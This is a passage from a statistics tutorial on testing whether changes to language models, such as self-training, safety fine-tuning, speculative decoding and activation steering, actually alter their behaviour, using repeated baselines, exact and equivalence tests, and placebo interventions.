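The changes after training clearly exceeded this baseline. STaR, which trains a model on its own solutions that reach the correct answer, raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, gaining 149 problems and losing 106. In 58 of the 106 losses, the success rate fell by more than 23.4 points, the largest change for any problem in twenty comparisons of the frozen copy with itself.

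Repeated runs did not protect against a bias that the intervention introduced. A third model was trained on a larger model's solutions. Its average accuracy hardly moved, from 55.0% to 54.6%, but it gained 161 problems and lost 177. It also picked up the larger model's wordy style, and the share of its answers that hit the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after one round of training. The frozen copy's answers stayed short, so rerunning it could not reproduce this bias. Accuracy among finished answers rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, though these probably came disproportionately from easier problems.

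### A baseline estimated from too few runs

Xu and colleagues also examined the expansion rate, a measure of whether training gives a model new abilities. Among problems that the original model failed in all 128 attempts, it is the share that the trained model solves at least once. On 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME mathematics competitions, the frozen copy failed 25 in every attempt at its first evaluation and solved 7 of those at its second, giving an expansion rate of 0.280 without any training.

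This happens because a model can fail all 128 attempts at a problem it sometimes solves. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 128 attempts 28% of the time. It then has a 72% chance of at least one success in the next 128.

Each of the seven problems had exactly one success at the second evaluation, so requiring two successes would lower the frozen copy's rate to 0 out of 25 in this one comparison. Xu and colleagues had more data, because every training experiment began with an evaluation of the untrained model. These eleven evaluations make 110 ordered before-and-after pairs.

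| Successes required | Frozen copy, one comparison | Frozen copy, 110 comparisons | Self-training by majority vote | Training on a larger model's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.280 | 0.176 | 0.143 | 0.545 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.058 | 0.048 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.023 | 0 | 0.455 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.364 |

In self-training by majority vote, a model trains on solutions whose final answer matches the most common one among its own attempts. When two successes are required, this method's expansion rate is 0.048, which is below the null value of 0.058. It would look like a small real effect if the null value were taken to be 0.

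The exact binomial confidence interval for 0 out of 25 extends to 13.7%, which would have given some warning. The estimate from 110 pairwise comparisons is also uncertain, because each evaluation appears in 20 of them and they are therefore far from independent. Xu and colleagues resampled whole evaluations and got an interval from 0.038 to 0.078.

To find out how many evaluations are enough, they recalculated the two-success rate for every subset of the eleven. Sets of four gave rates from 0.022 to 0.098, so four are too few. Sets of nine gave 0.043 to 0.066, and they take nine as the point where the estimate settles. The evidence that nine are enough is weaker, because any two sets of nine share at least seven evaluations and are bound to agree closely. Rates from nine new evaluations could differ more.

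A formula can sometimes replace repeated runs. Xu and colleagues used binomial probabilities to calculate a null value of 0.044 for two successes. This is probably too low, because the calculation assumes that a problem with no success in 1,408 attempts is impossible, but it is inside the interval from the repeated runs. For the solved-or-unsolved rule, the binomial calculation matched the measured baseline almost exactly. For single answers at temperature 0, it predicts no changes, but 18.9% of the frozen copy's verdicts changed on the set of 1,163 problems.

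### An exact test for each problem

Xu and colleagues abandoned the expansion rate and tested each problem separately. They pooled the eleven baseline evaluations, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem. Suppose the untrained model succeeded in $y$ of these, and the trained model in $x$ of its 128. If both have the same success rate, the $x+y$ successes are equally likely to fall on any of the 1,536 attempts. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that at least $x$ of them fall among the trained model's 128.

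If the untrained model never succeeded and the trained model succeeded twice, the p-value is

$$\frac{128 \times 127}{1536 \times 1535} \approx 0.007.$$

A single success gives a p-value of $128/1536 = 0.083$, so one success isn't enough to show a change. Pooling the baseline evaluations makes the test much more sensitive. With only one baseline evaluation, two successes would give a p-value of 0.25, and a p-value below 0.01 would require seven.

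After a correction for testing 60 problems at once, the model that learned from the larger model's solutions had improved on 36 problems, and the one trained by majority vote had improved on 19. The gap was clearest on the 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Learning from the larger model improved results on 8 to 11 of these, depending on the training seed, and the self-training methods improved results on 0 to 2. The researchers also held out each of the eleven baseline evaluations in turn and treated it as the trained model, and the test showed no improvements in any of them.

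The eleven trials produced no false alarms, which is encouraging but limited evidence, because the paper calculates that the true chance of a false alarm in such a trial could be as high as 24%. Without the correction for multiple tests, 13 of 660 individual tests (2%) had a p-value of 0.05 or less. This is well below the nominal rate of 5%, although the paper describes it as close. Exact tests on small counts, such as McNemar's, are often conservative in this way.

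The test can also miss real improvements. On a problem that the untrained model never solved, the trained model's success rate must reach about 2.4% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Across all seeds, learning from the larger model improved five of the ten problems of this kind and the self-training methods together improved two, which is not a significant difference. Xu and colleagues therefore limit their claim to problems that the untrained model rarely solves.

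Pooling assumes that evaluations from different days are interchangeable. The researchers checked this assumption and found that the eleven counts varied about as much as binomial sampling predicts. A safety team could use the same test to look for harmful requests that the original model almost never complies with but the modified model sometimes does. The results would apply only to the requests tested.

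### A safety finding that did not repeat

Xu and colleagues also checked whether self-training made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. With only 10 prompts, the refusal rate appeared to fall by 10 points. They then wrote 50 prompts, sampled four answers to each, and ran the measurement three times on the same saved models. For the model trained by majority vote, the refusal rate changed by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points in the three runs.

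The fall of 11.5 points was statistically significant (95% interval −19.6 to −3.4), even though the analysis allowed for correlation between answers to the same prompt. All three runs used the same model weights and prompts, and only the sampled answers differed. A team that ran the measurement only once could, by chance, have reported either a safety problem or no change.

The results do not support the paper's conclusion that any change is smaller than about 11 points. That figure is roughly the smallest change that 50 prompts would usually detect, not an upper limit on the change, and the interval from the second run includes much larger falls. The three results average −4.5 points. More runs on the same 50 prompts would not reduce the uncertainty due to the choice of prompts.

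### Comparing whole answers

Labelling an answer as a refusal or as compliance discards most of what it contains. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, test whether the distribution of complete answers to a prompt has changed. Their procedure works for a change to the prompt or to the model:

1. Draw $k$ answers from the original version and $k$ from the modified one.
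2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that the similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.
3. Collect the similarities between pairs of original answers, and separately the similarities between original and modified answers.
4. Measure how far apart the two collections are. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.
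5. Shuffle the labels "original" and "modified" among the $2k$ answers, repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and calculate the p-value as in any other permutation test.

The similarities among the unchanged model's answers are the baseline. The analyst has to shuffle whole answers, not similarities, because each answer contributes to many similarities. With 20 answers from each version, 590 similarities come from only 40 answers.

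In one experiment, GPT-4 answered a healthcare question with and without an instruction to play a role. The divergence was significant for a comedian (0.32) but not for a doctor (0.22). Two small samples from the same distribution always differ somewhat, so a divergence such as 0.22 is hard to interpret without its null distribution.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of similarity and distance measures. Rauba and colleagues tested eight roles with several distance measures. The Jensen–Shannon divergence gave two significant results, and three versions of the energy distance gave eight each. Of four embedding models, one gave three significant results and the others gave eight each. The extra results needn't be false positives, since any role instruction probably alters the answers a little. However, an analyst who tries several measures and reports the one with the smallest p-value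 no longer controls the false-positive rate.

A small p-value from this test shows that the answers changed, but not how. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use language models to describe the differences. They group prompts by topic and collect both versions' answers. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes how the versions differ. A second language model then scores how well answers to new prompts from the same group fit that description, without being given the version labels. A rank test checks whether the scores separate the two versions, with a correction for the number of descriptions.

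The new prompts are essential because a description written to fit 20 pairs of answers will usually fit those pairs, even if they differ only by chance.

One of their case studies tested Llama3-8B after an edit to ten facts. A conventional yes/no test of the model's values and personality showed almost no change. When the models answered prompts from the same source at length, the new method confirmed an average of 41 of 135 descriptions. The edited model often digressed into the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, and one of the edited facts concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital. The edited model was also more willing to justify harm or deception.

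Pope and colleagues also tested the method on a version of Llama2-7B trained to forget Harry Potter. It confirmed none of 135 descriptions on the values and personality prompts, but an average of 10 of 50 on factual completion prompts. They take the zero as evidence that the method does not report differences that don't exist. But training had changed this model, so the method may have missed real effects. Running it on two sets of answers from the same model would measure false positives more directly.

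A description is confirmed if it helps a language model tell the two versions apart, but some of its details may still be wrong. The method can also miss rare failures because it samples typical answers.

### Showing that nothing changed

Rauba and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with several other language models and found a significant difference for only two. The rest are very unlikely to have exactly the same distribution of answers as GPT-4, so the test must have had too few answers to detect the differences. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed, especially in a small study.

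An equivalence test reverses the null hypothesis. The analyst chooses a margin $\Delta$, the smallest change that would matter, and the null hypothesis becomes that the true change is at least that large. There are two one-sided tests, one against a change of $+\Delta$ or more and one against a change of $-\Delta$ or less. The versions count as equivalent only if both tests reject. At the 5% level, this happens when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin:

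$$|\bar d| + 1.645\,SE < \Delta.$$

Suppose a change meant only to make a model faster lowers compliance by 1 point on the invented benchmark, with the clustered standard error of 2.65 points. The ordinary p-value is 0.71, but this does not show that safety was unaffected. The 90% interval runs from −5.4 to +3.4 points, so the data do not establish equivalence within 3 points, or even within 5.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, applied such a test to speculative decoding, a method for making models faster. A small draft model proposes the next few words and the large model checks them, so a badly behaved draft model could make the large model's answers less safe. Kadadekar compared answers with and without speculative decoding, using a 3-point margin, and 25 of 27 comparisons passed. In the other two, both versions had the maximum score, where the usual standard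 error formula doesn't work.

The paper also reports that the smallest change the study could reliably detect was 7.4 to 8.3 points. That implies a standard error of at least 2.6 points and a 90% interval extending at least 4.3 points either side of the estimate, which is too wide to fit within a margin of 3 points. The tests that passed must therefore have used smaller standard errors, probably from calculations that used the pairing.

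The counts of changed answers are easier to interpret. Under the strict rule for accepting the draft model's words, 2,592 of 2,859 answers were identical character for character, and the safety verdict changed in only 10 of the other 267. Under a looser rule, between 2 and 4 of 953 verdicts changed in each of three pairs of models. McNemar's test was not significant for any pair, and could not have been, because the smallest possible p-value with at most four changed verdicts is 0.125.

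The small number of changed verdicts is the evidence of equivalence. If only 4 of 953 verdicts changed, the average over those prompts cannot have moved by more than 0.42 percentage points. If the prompts are treated as independent draws, the exact 95% interval for the share of verdicts that change extends to about 1.1%, so the average for similar prompts is unlikely to move by more than 1.1 points. These limits apply to the whole set. If all four changes were among the 100 prompts from AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the refusal rate on those prompts could have moved by 4 points.

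Kadadekar also required a standardised effect size below 0.1, and acknowledges setting this cutoff after seeing the data. An analyst should fix the margin beforehand, based on what change would be harmful. A margin of 3 percentage points may be reasonable for a model that complies with 20% of harmful requests, but a rise of 3 points would quadruple the rate for a model that complies with 1%. Safety teams that care only about a rise in harmful answers can use just one of the two one-sided tests.

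Before their main tests, Sheng and colleagues set an equivalence margin of 5 points for comparing their learned correction with a simple instruction to move the arm back to an earlier position. When a timer triggered the simple move, the success rates differed by 0.7 points, but the 90% interval extended beyond the margin in an analysis that allowed for drift between rounds. They therefore reported detecting no difference and did not claim that the methods were equivalent.

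### The same weights every time

Repeated runs of a model all use the same weights, so they don't capture variation between training runs. Xu and colleagues trained three models by the same majority-vote recipe with different seeds. Using an exact test, they found improvements on 19 of the 60 AIME problems for one model, but on only 4 for each of the others. Average accuracy rose by 3.3 points for the first model, fell by 1.5 for the second and rose by 0.7 for the third. The 19 improvements are probably real for that model, since the frozen copy showed none, but they are a poor guide to the recipe's usual effect.

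## Placebo interventions

Almost any fine-tuning changes some of a model's answers. Fraser and colleagues, for example, found that even fine-tuning on harmless instruction data made models fulfil more unsafe requests. If compliance falls after safety fine-tuning, the safety examples may be the cause, but the same amount of training on cookery questions might have had the same effect. Researchers can use a placebo intervention to distinguish these explanations. They make it by the same procedure as the real intervention but leave out the supposed active ingredient, then compare the two results. Running the unchanged model again is not enough, because it involves no training.

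### What a placebo must share and what it must lack

Social scientists borrowed the word "placebo" from medicine for an analysis that should find nothing. Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (2023), collected 110 such tests from political science journals and sorted them by what the researchers had altered. One study found that Ukrainian precincts with better reception of Russian television news gave more votes to pro-Russian parties in 2014. Those precincts might have favoured Russia anyway, so the researchers repeated the analysis with one part changed at a time. A benchmark study can change the same parts:

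| Altered part | Television study | Benchmark equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Reception of Russian sports channels | Fine-tuning on neutral data |
| Outcome | Share of Russian speakers, which the broadcasts could not have changed | A score that safety training should not affect, such as whether answers are in the language of the request |
| Population | Owners of satellite televisions, who did not rely on the local signal | Requests whose answers should stay the same, such as harmless ones |

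Write $\delta$ for the true effect, $b$ for bias and $\varepsilon$ for sampling error. The real and placebo analyses give the estimates

$$\hat\delta = \delta + b + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat\delta_p = \delta_p + b_p + \varepsilon_p.$$

An informative placebo has no effect of its own ($\delta_p = 0$), but its bias and sampling error behave like those of the real analysis. Suppose a team scored the original model with one judge and the modified model with a stricter one. The stricter judge must also score the placebo model's answers, or the placebo won't reveal the bias from switching judges. Eggers and colleagues therefore want the placebo analysis to differ from the real one as little as possible. Harmless requests are a doubtful placebo because safety training often makes a model refuse some of them, so $\delta_p$ may not be zero.

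A non-significant placebo result is weaker evidence about the standard error than a significant one. Suppose a placebo gives a significant result 5% of the time if the standard error is right, and 40% of the time if it omits a large source of variation. By Bayes' rule, one significant result multiplies the odds of an omission by 8 (0.40/0.05), while one non-significant result divides them by only about 1.6 (0.95/0.60). It takes five independent non-significant results to divide the odds by about 10.

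Eggers and colleagues wrote about observational studies, whose authors have to find a placebo in data that already exist. Someone who modifies language models can build as many placebos as the budget allows and use their results as a null distribution. The main options support different claims:

| Comparison | What it keeps | What it leaves out | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real recipe with new seeds | Everything but the random numbers | Nothing | The recipe has this average effect, with this spread |
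| Fine-tuning on neutral or scrambled data | Amount of data, training settings | Safety content, or the link between requests and answers | The content of the training data matters |
| A neutral prompt of equal length | Length, layout, position | The safety instruction | The meaning of the instruction matters |
| A random steering direction | Layer, strength | The link to the behaviour | This direction does more than a disturbance of similar size |

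### Retraining with new seeds

Comparing copies of a model trained with the real recipe shows how much the recipe's effect varies from run to run. These copies aren't placebos, because their training includes the component being tested.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos report a standard deviation of 4.4 points between the three models they trained to reason in Greek. They describe training variance as roughly twice the ±3.4 points of error from sampling items. This comparison is loose, because if ±3.4 is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points and the standard deviation between runs is about 2.5 times as large. The 4.4-point estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 28 points if scores are normally distributed.

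The seed controlled only the starting values of the trainable weights and the order of the examples. The low-scoring run had a logic score of 35.6, against 56.2 and 54.0 in the others, and 41% of its answers lacked the final line required by the prompt, against 10% and 3%. Although accuracy varied between runs, all three models reasoned in Greek, which was the aim of the training.

With a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, a comparison of two recipes needs about

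$$n = 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each to detect a difference of $\Delta$. Kirouane and Petrocheilos wanted a 90% chance of detection at the 5% level, for which $z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta$ is about 3.24. That is where their figure of 11 runs per recipe for the largest effect, 6.3 points, comes from. An effect of 3.2 points required 40. If compliance in the invented example varied as much between runs as their accuracy scores did, a difference of 5 points would require 17.

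If a team trains ten models with its safety recipe and compliance falls by about 5 points in all of them, the recipe clearly lowers compliance on the tested requests. The drop could come from the safety examples or from the training itself, since all ten models went through the same amount of training and none of the runs separates the two effects.

### Neutral and scrambled training data

A neutral dataset has the same number of examples as the safety dataset, and they are of similar length but cover subjects unrelated to safety. A scrambled dataset keeps the safety dataset's texts but pairs each request with the answer to a different request. Scrambled data matches the vocabulary and style of the safety data exactly, which neutral data can't do.

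The effect of scrambling the responses across prompts depends on the data. If every example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, scrambling changes almost nothing, and the placebo is nearly the same as the real treatment. If half of the examples are harmless requests with helpful answers, scrambling produces a dataset that teaches the model to refuse at random. Comparing the real treatment with that placebo shows whether the model learned when to refuse, but not whether it learned to refuse more often, because both datasets contain the same number of refusals.

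In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better answers, random rewards are a natural placebo. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used this control when they trained a model to stop skipping the requested answer format. The share of answers that skipped the format fell from 24% to 2.5% with real rewards but stayed flat with random ones, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

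Placebos can also show that a seemingly sensible ingredient has no detectable effect. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) tested whether small code-writing models can use information about their own errors to repair failed programs. In one experiment, İşcan trained an adapter (a small set of added weights) on error information and a placebo adapter on data that assigned the errors to the wrong tasks. Each version then had four attempts at each of 40 tasks that earlier attempts had failed to solve. A task counted as solved if any attempt passed the public tests.

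| Version | Tasks solved, of 40 |
|---|---|
| No adapter | 8 |
| Adapter trained on real errors | 8 |
| Adapter trained on misassigned errors | 10 |

The model solved eight difficult tasks with the real adapter, and it solved just as many in four more attempts with no adapter. Without the comparison with no adapter, a reader might have credited the real adapter with the eight solutions.

İşcan preregistered a two-part rule. An intervention must first beat the untouched model, to show that it has an effect, and then beat its placebo, to show that its content is responsible. The real adapter failed at the first step. Under the rule, an intervention that passes the first step but fails the second counts as working through its form instead of its content. A study this small can't support that conclusion, because failing to detect an advantage over the placebo isn't evidence that there is none.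 When two versions differ by two tasks, McNemar's test can't give a p-value below 0.5, and significance at the 5% level requires a gap of at least six tasks out of 40. İşcan did not test for equivalence and doesn't claim it.

### A p-value from placebo models

Suppose the team behind the invented benchmark trains 19 placebo models. Each one gets as many examples as the safety-tuned model, under the same settings, but with neutral content and its own seed. In two of the 19, compliance moves by 5 points or more, up or down. The safety-tuned model also moved by 5 points, so three of the 20 models moved at least that far:

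$$p = \frac{1+2}{1+19} = \frac{3}{20} = 0.15.$$

(This is the formula for permutation p-values, with placebo models in place of relabelled tables.) The paired test gave 0.005 for the same fall.

Both p-values are correct, but they are for different null hypotheses. The paired test's null hypothesis is that the original and modified models are equally likely to comply, and 0.005 is strong evidence against it. The test would also reject this hypothesis for many placebo models. With a standard error of 1.79 points, any change of more than 3.5 points is significant. If five of the 19 placebo models changed by more than that, the paired test would have been significant for 26% of models trained without safety data.

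The placebo test's null hypothesis is that safety data and neutral data produce the same distribution of models. Under this hypothesis, the safety-tuned model is equally likely to take any rank among the 20 models, provided the team treats them all alike. For example, if the team tried several learning rates for the safety data and kept the best result, it must do the same for every placebo.

Neutral training may shift compliance too. If the placebo models complied with 3 points more requests on average, a fall of 5 points would put the safety-tuned model 8 points below a typical placebo, but a ranking by distance from the original model would miss this. The team can instead rank the 20 models by how far each is from the average of all 20. (Measuring every distance from the placebo average would be slightly unfair, because each placebo has helped to determine that average and the safety-tuned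 model hasn't.)

With 19 placebos, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. Passing a Bonferroni threshold for 18 comparisons would take at least 359 placebos, which is impractical for most training recipes. Training several safety-tuned models is more efficient. The team can then permute the labels "safety" and "placebo" among whole training runs and compare the two average compliance rates.

| Safety runs | Placebo runs | Ways to assign the labels | Smallest two-sided p-value |
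|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

Eight training runs, split evenly between safety and neutral data, can produce a smaller p-value than 20 runs with only one safety-tuned model. They can also be used to estimate the recipe's average effect, which a single safety-tuned model can't do with any precision. An even split also keeps the test roughly valid for a claim about averages even if safety data makes models more variable than neutral data does.

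All these models answer the same 400 requests, so the placebo test accounts for variation in training runs and outputs but not in the choice of requests. If safety data makes models stricter about some subjects and laxer about others, the result could depend on how many requests the benchmark has about each subject.

### Neutral prompts

A placebo for a system prompt takes minutes to write. It should have the same length, layout and position as the real prompt but omit the safety instruction. Cartagena and Teixeira compared their instruction to check authorisation with a neutral prompt, which served as a placebo.

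In a second experiment on code repair, İşcan put information about error patterns into the prompt and compared it with a placebo that kept the prompt's structure but removed the task-relevant content. The models solved 10 of the 40 tasks with the real information and 12 with the placebo. As with the adapters, a two-task gap is far too small to show that the placebo was better.

İşcan cites earlier research in which changing only the prompt template reduced performance to random guessing, with the largest effects in small models. The effect of any one neutral prompt is therefore a single draw from a wide distribution. Neutral wording may also change behaviour. For instance, telling a model that it is a helpful assistant could make it more willing to comply.

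A team can write 19 neutral prompts and calculate a p-value as it would for placebo models, but that p-value applies only to one wording of the safety prompt. To show that the instruction's meaning matters, the team should also write several versions of the safety prompt and permute the labels among all the prompts.

### Random steering directions

In activation steering, the usual placebo is a vector with a random direction and the same length as the steering vector. It disturbs the model but is not designed to affect the behaviour under study. Researchers often assume that it will have little effect.

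Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, found that steering with a random vector can change model behaviour. They steered OLMo-3.1-32B while it wrote stories, to change the share of social events, meaning events that altered relationships between characters. They generated 100 stories for each condition and strength, matched by random seed. Their control was one random vector at right angles to the steering vector. On its own, the random vector lowered the share of social events by 6.58 percentage points at the second-highest strength (95% interval −11.16 to −1.92) and by 7.81 at the highest (−12.85 to −2.66).

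Real steering had considerably larger effects than the random vector. At the second-highest strength, steering towards social events raised their share by 17.13 points, and steering away lowered it by 24.36. Measured against the random vector instead of no steering, the increase was 23.70 points and the decrease was 17.78.

At half that strength, the conclusion depended on the comparison. Steering towards social events raised their share by 3.60 points over no steering, which was not significant ($p = 0.153$), but by 6.65 points over the random vector, which was significant ($p = 0.006$). About half of the 6.65-point difference arose because the random vector lowered the share. The result therefore doesn't support the claim that steering at this strength produces more social events than no steering.

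The p-value of 0.006 also treats the random vector as fixed. Another random vector might have raised the share of social events, and writing more stories with the same vector would not reveal this. All 100 stories share one vector, so they form a single cluster. Jung and colleagues accordingly call their single random direction a limited control.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, selected 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength from a study of four models and seven behaviours. Raj compared the real vector in each combination with 20 random directions of the same length and 20 directions built from the real data with shuffled labels. A third set of controls used random directions that disturbed answers to unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 points on average, while the average effect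 of each kind of control was close to zero.

Individual controls can change the behaviour even when their average effect is close to zero, because half might push it up and half push it down. The real vector's effect therefore has to be compared with the spread of the controls, which 20 directions estimate only roughly. Raj recorded how often the real vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its controls, but treated this as descriptive, not as a significance test.

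### Random directions that resemble the real one

In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examined how closely random directions resemble the vector they are meant to test. They built the vector by contrastive activation addition, which averages, over $n$ paired examples, the difference $d_i$ between the model's internal activations for the positive and negative versions. The vector was meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers steered Qwen3-14B and measured its relative preference between two possible answers on 128 items.

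They did not match the vectors by length, because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees. Instead they measured disruption on unrelated prompts with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when steering leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged. They then adjusted the strength of every vector until its average divergence, $\kappa$, lay between 0.09 and 0.11. For a small intervention that adds $c$ times the vector $v$, the change in a behaviour score $s$ is approximately

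$$\Delta s \approx c\,(g\cdot v), \qquad\text{with}\qquad c \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{v\cdot Fv}},$$

where the gradient $g$ measures how fast the score rises in each direction and the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the word probabilities are to movement in each direction. With $\kappa$ fixed, a vector's effect depends on how well it lines up with the behaviour, relative to how much it disturbs everything else.

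Luo and colleagues compared the real vector with 320 directions from each of three families. The first family is isotropic, meaning its directions are equally likely to point anywhere. The second consists of random directions within the eight dimensions along which the activations vary most, found by principal component analysis (PCA). In the third, the sign-randomised family, each difference $d_i$ is reversed with probability one half before averaging. If the labels "positive" and "negative" within each pair were arbitrary, the real vector would be another member of this third family, so the comparison is a permutation test on the examples used to build the vector.

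The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The table gives the cosines with the real vector alongside the test results.

| Family | At least as effective as the real vector | Adjusted p-value | Standard deviation of cosine | Share with cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
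| PCA | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The study uses Holm's adjustment, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by 3 and leaves the largest unchanged unless that would put it below the adjusted value of a smaller one. The smallest p-value becomes $3 \times 1/321 = 0.009$ and passes the study's threshold of 0.01, but the largest, $5/321 = 0.016$, does not. All three comparisons would have passed at the 5% level.

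The four sign-randomised directions that beat the real vector were close copies of it, with cosines of 0.93, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.80. Among the sign-randomised directions, the rank correlation between a direction's cosine with the real vector and its effect was 0.94. The last row therefore may not show that the labels added too little to pass the test.

Reversing half of the differences at random might seem likely to cancel out any trace of the real vector. It does shrink the average, but matching on disruption scales the shrunken vector up again, and what matters is then its direction. Let $u$ be the unit vector along the real average. The part of a sign-randomised vector that lies along $u$ has a standard deviation of $\mathrm{rms}(d_i^\top u)/\sqrt n$, and the vector's whole length is about $\mathrm{rms}(\|d_i\|)/\sqrt n$, where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. Dividing the first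 by the second removes $\sqrt n$:

$$\mathrm{sd}(\cos) \approx A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}(d_i^\top u)}{\mathrm{rms}(\|d_i\|)}.$$

In this case $A$ was 0.606, near the measured 0.577. Adding more pairs of examples won't reduce $A$, because it does not depend on $n$. Luo and colleagues simulated the family for 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, and the standard deviation of the cosine was never below 0.44, though all the models came from two related series.

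In the extreme case, suppose all the differences $d_i$ pointed in the same direction, as they would for a perfectly consistent behaviour. Every sign-randomised average would lie along that line. After rescaling, about half of the placebos would be identical to the real vector and half would be its exact opposite, so the p-value would be around 0.5 however large the real vector's effect was.

The false-positive rate would still be correct. If the labels are arbitrary, the real vector is equally likely to take any rank, however similar the vectors are. But the test would be less able to detect a real effect, because many of the placebos contain a large part of whatever would produce that effect. The p-value of 0.016 is therefore valid, but failing at the 1% level doesn't show that unrelated directions work as well as the real one. Dropping the closely aligned placebos would not be a simple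 fix, because the real vector would no longer be exchangeable with those that remained.

The isotropic family has the opposite limitation. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to any given vector, so beating this family shows only that the real vector does better than unrelated ones. The real vector may not be the only effective direction, or even an unusual one. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 with the real vector had 73% of its effect on average, and isotropic directions had 26.5%.

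Luo and colleagues calculated the cosines after seeing the results, and they let the registered verdict stand. The registered test also required the real vector to do well on the items where it helped least, and on those items it failed against all three families. They don't know how often this part of the test would detect a real effect, but it can be passed, since a vector that steered text towards French later met all the requirements in two models.

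The same study also used a placebo that changed the items instead of the vector. For each of 64 facts, one prompt came from a user who was wrong and another from a user who was right. Reducing sycophancy should improve scores when the user is wrong and barely change them when the user is right, so the prompts from correct users serve as a placebo population. The study tested two models with two scoring methods each. Steering improved scores with mistaken users in all four combinations, but in three of them it also lowered scores with correct users. In those three, the vector may just have made the model disagree with users more often.

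### Placebos that carry part of the treatment

The same difficulty arises outside steering. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, a reply by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), defends their earlier report that scientists publish more after they start using language models. The original study dated adoption from the first month in which a detector flagged one of an author's abstracts. Critics replaced the detector with uninformative flags, including random ones, and saw a similar jump in output. They concluded that the dating method could have produced the whole result.

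Kusumegi and colleagues reply that the placebo was contaminated. Prolific authors are more likely to receive either kind of flag, and authors whom the detector had classed as adopters were 1.3 to 1.5 times as common in the placebo group as expected by chance. The placebo group would therefore show part of any real increase in output. When they made random flags as frequent as the detector's, the estimate based on the detector's flags was still about 13% more output after adoption (95% interval 7% to 18%). They claim only an association, because scientists choose whether to use language models.

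In safety fine-tuning, refusals in the neutral data are the likely source of placebo contamination. General instruction datasets can include polite refusals, and a model trained on them may become more cautious. If the placebo produces a share $f$ of the real intervention's effect $\delta$, the difference between the two is only $(1-f)\delta$. With $f = 0.4$, a true effect of 5 points would look like 3. Because contamination shrinks the difference, it makes a significant result more convincing and a non-significant result less convincing. Teams can check for it by searching the placebo data for refusals or, in steering, by publishing the cosines between the placebo and real vectors.

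Errors in the other direction are also possible. Scrambled data might damage a model so badly that it gives incoherent answers, which a judge would not count as compliance. Harmless data might raise compliance and make an ineffective safety dataset look effective by comparison. Reporting how the placebo-trained model differs from the original lets readers see such problems.

### Testing the difference

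Researchers often report that the real intervention had a significant effect and the placebo did not, and treat this as proof that the active ingredient works. The statistician Andrew Gelman warns against this in a blog post. The difference between a significant and a non-significant result may not itself be significant, and the true effect of a placebo is rarely exactly zero, so a large enough study would usually detect an effect.

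A commenter on the post gives an example with a real effect of 2.5 and a placebo effect of 0.5, each with a standard error of 1.0. Only the real effect is significant. The difference between them is 2.0 with a standard error of $\sqrt{1^2+1^2} = 1.41$, which gives a ratio of 1.4 and a p-value of about 0.16. The commenter still thinks the placebo result makes the real one more credible, and doubts that equality of the two effects is the right null hypothesis. That is reasonable when the placebo is a check on the method, as in the television study. But a claim that safety examples lower compliance more than neutral ones do requires a test of the difference.

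In the invented example, suppose one placebo model complies with 2 points fewer requests than the original, and this change has the same standard error as the safety-tuned model's, 1.79 points. The p-values are 0.26 for the placebo and 0.005 for the safety-tuned model, but the two changes differ by only 3 points. The commenter's formula would give this difference a standard error of 2.53 points, which is too large if the changes are positively correlated. They usually are, because both are measured against the same answers from the original model. A better test leaves out the original model and subtracts the placebo model's score from the safety-tuned model's score on each request. If the standard error of that paired difference were also 1.79 points, the p-value would be 0.09.

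This test compares two particular models, so a claim about the safety data in general still needs several training runs of each kind.

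## Null distributions estimated from many comparisons

In the invented example, the paired p-value of 0.005 comes from comparing a z-value of 2.80 (the fall in compliance divided by its standard error) with a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An analyst who has only one comparison must take this null distribution from theory, but can check it when there are hundreds. If the intervention did not change most of the measured behaviours, most of the z-values come from the null distribution, and a histogram of them shows its actual centre and width.

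### Fitting the bulk of the results

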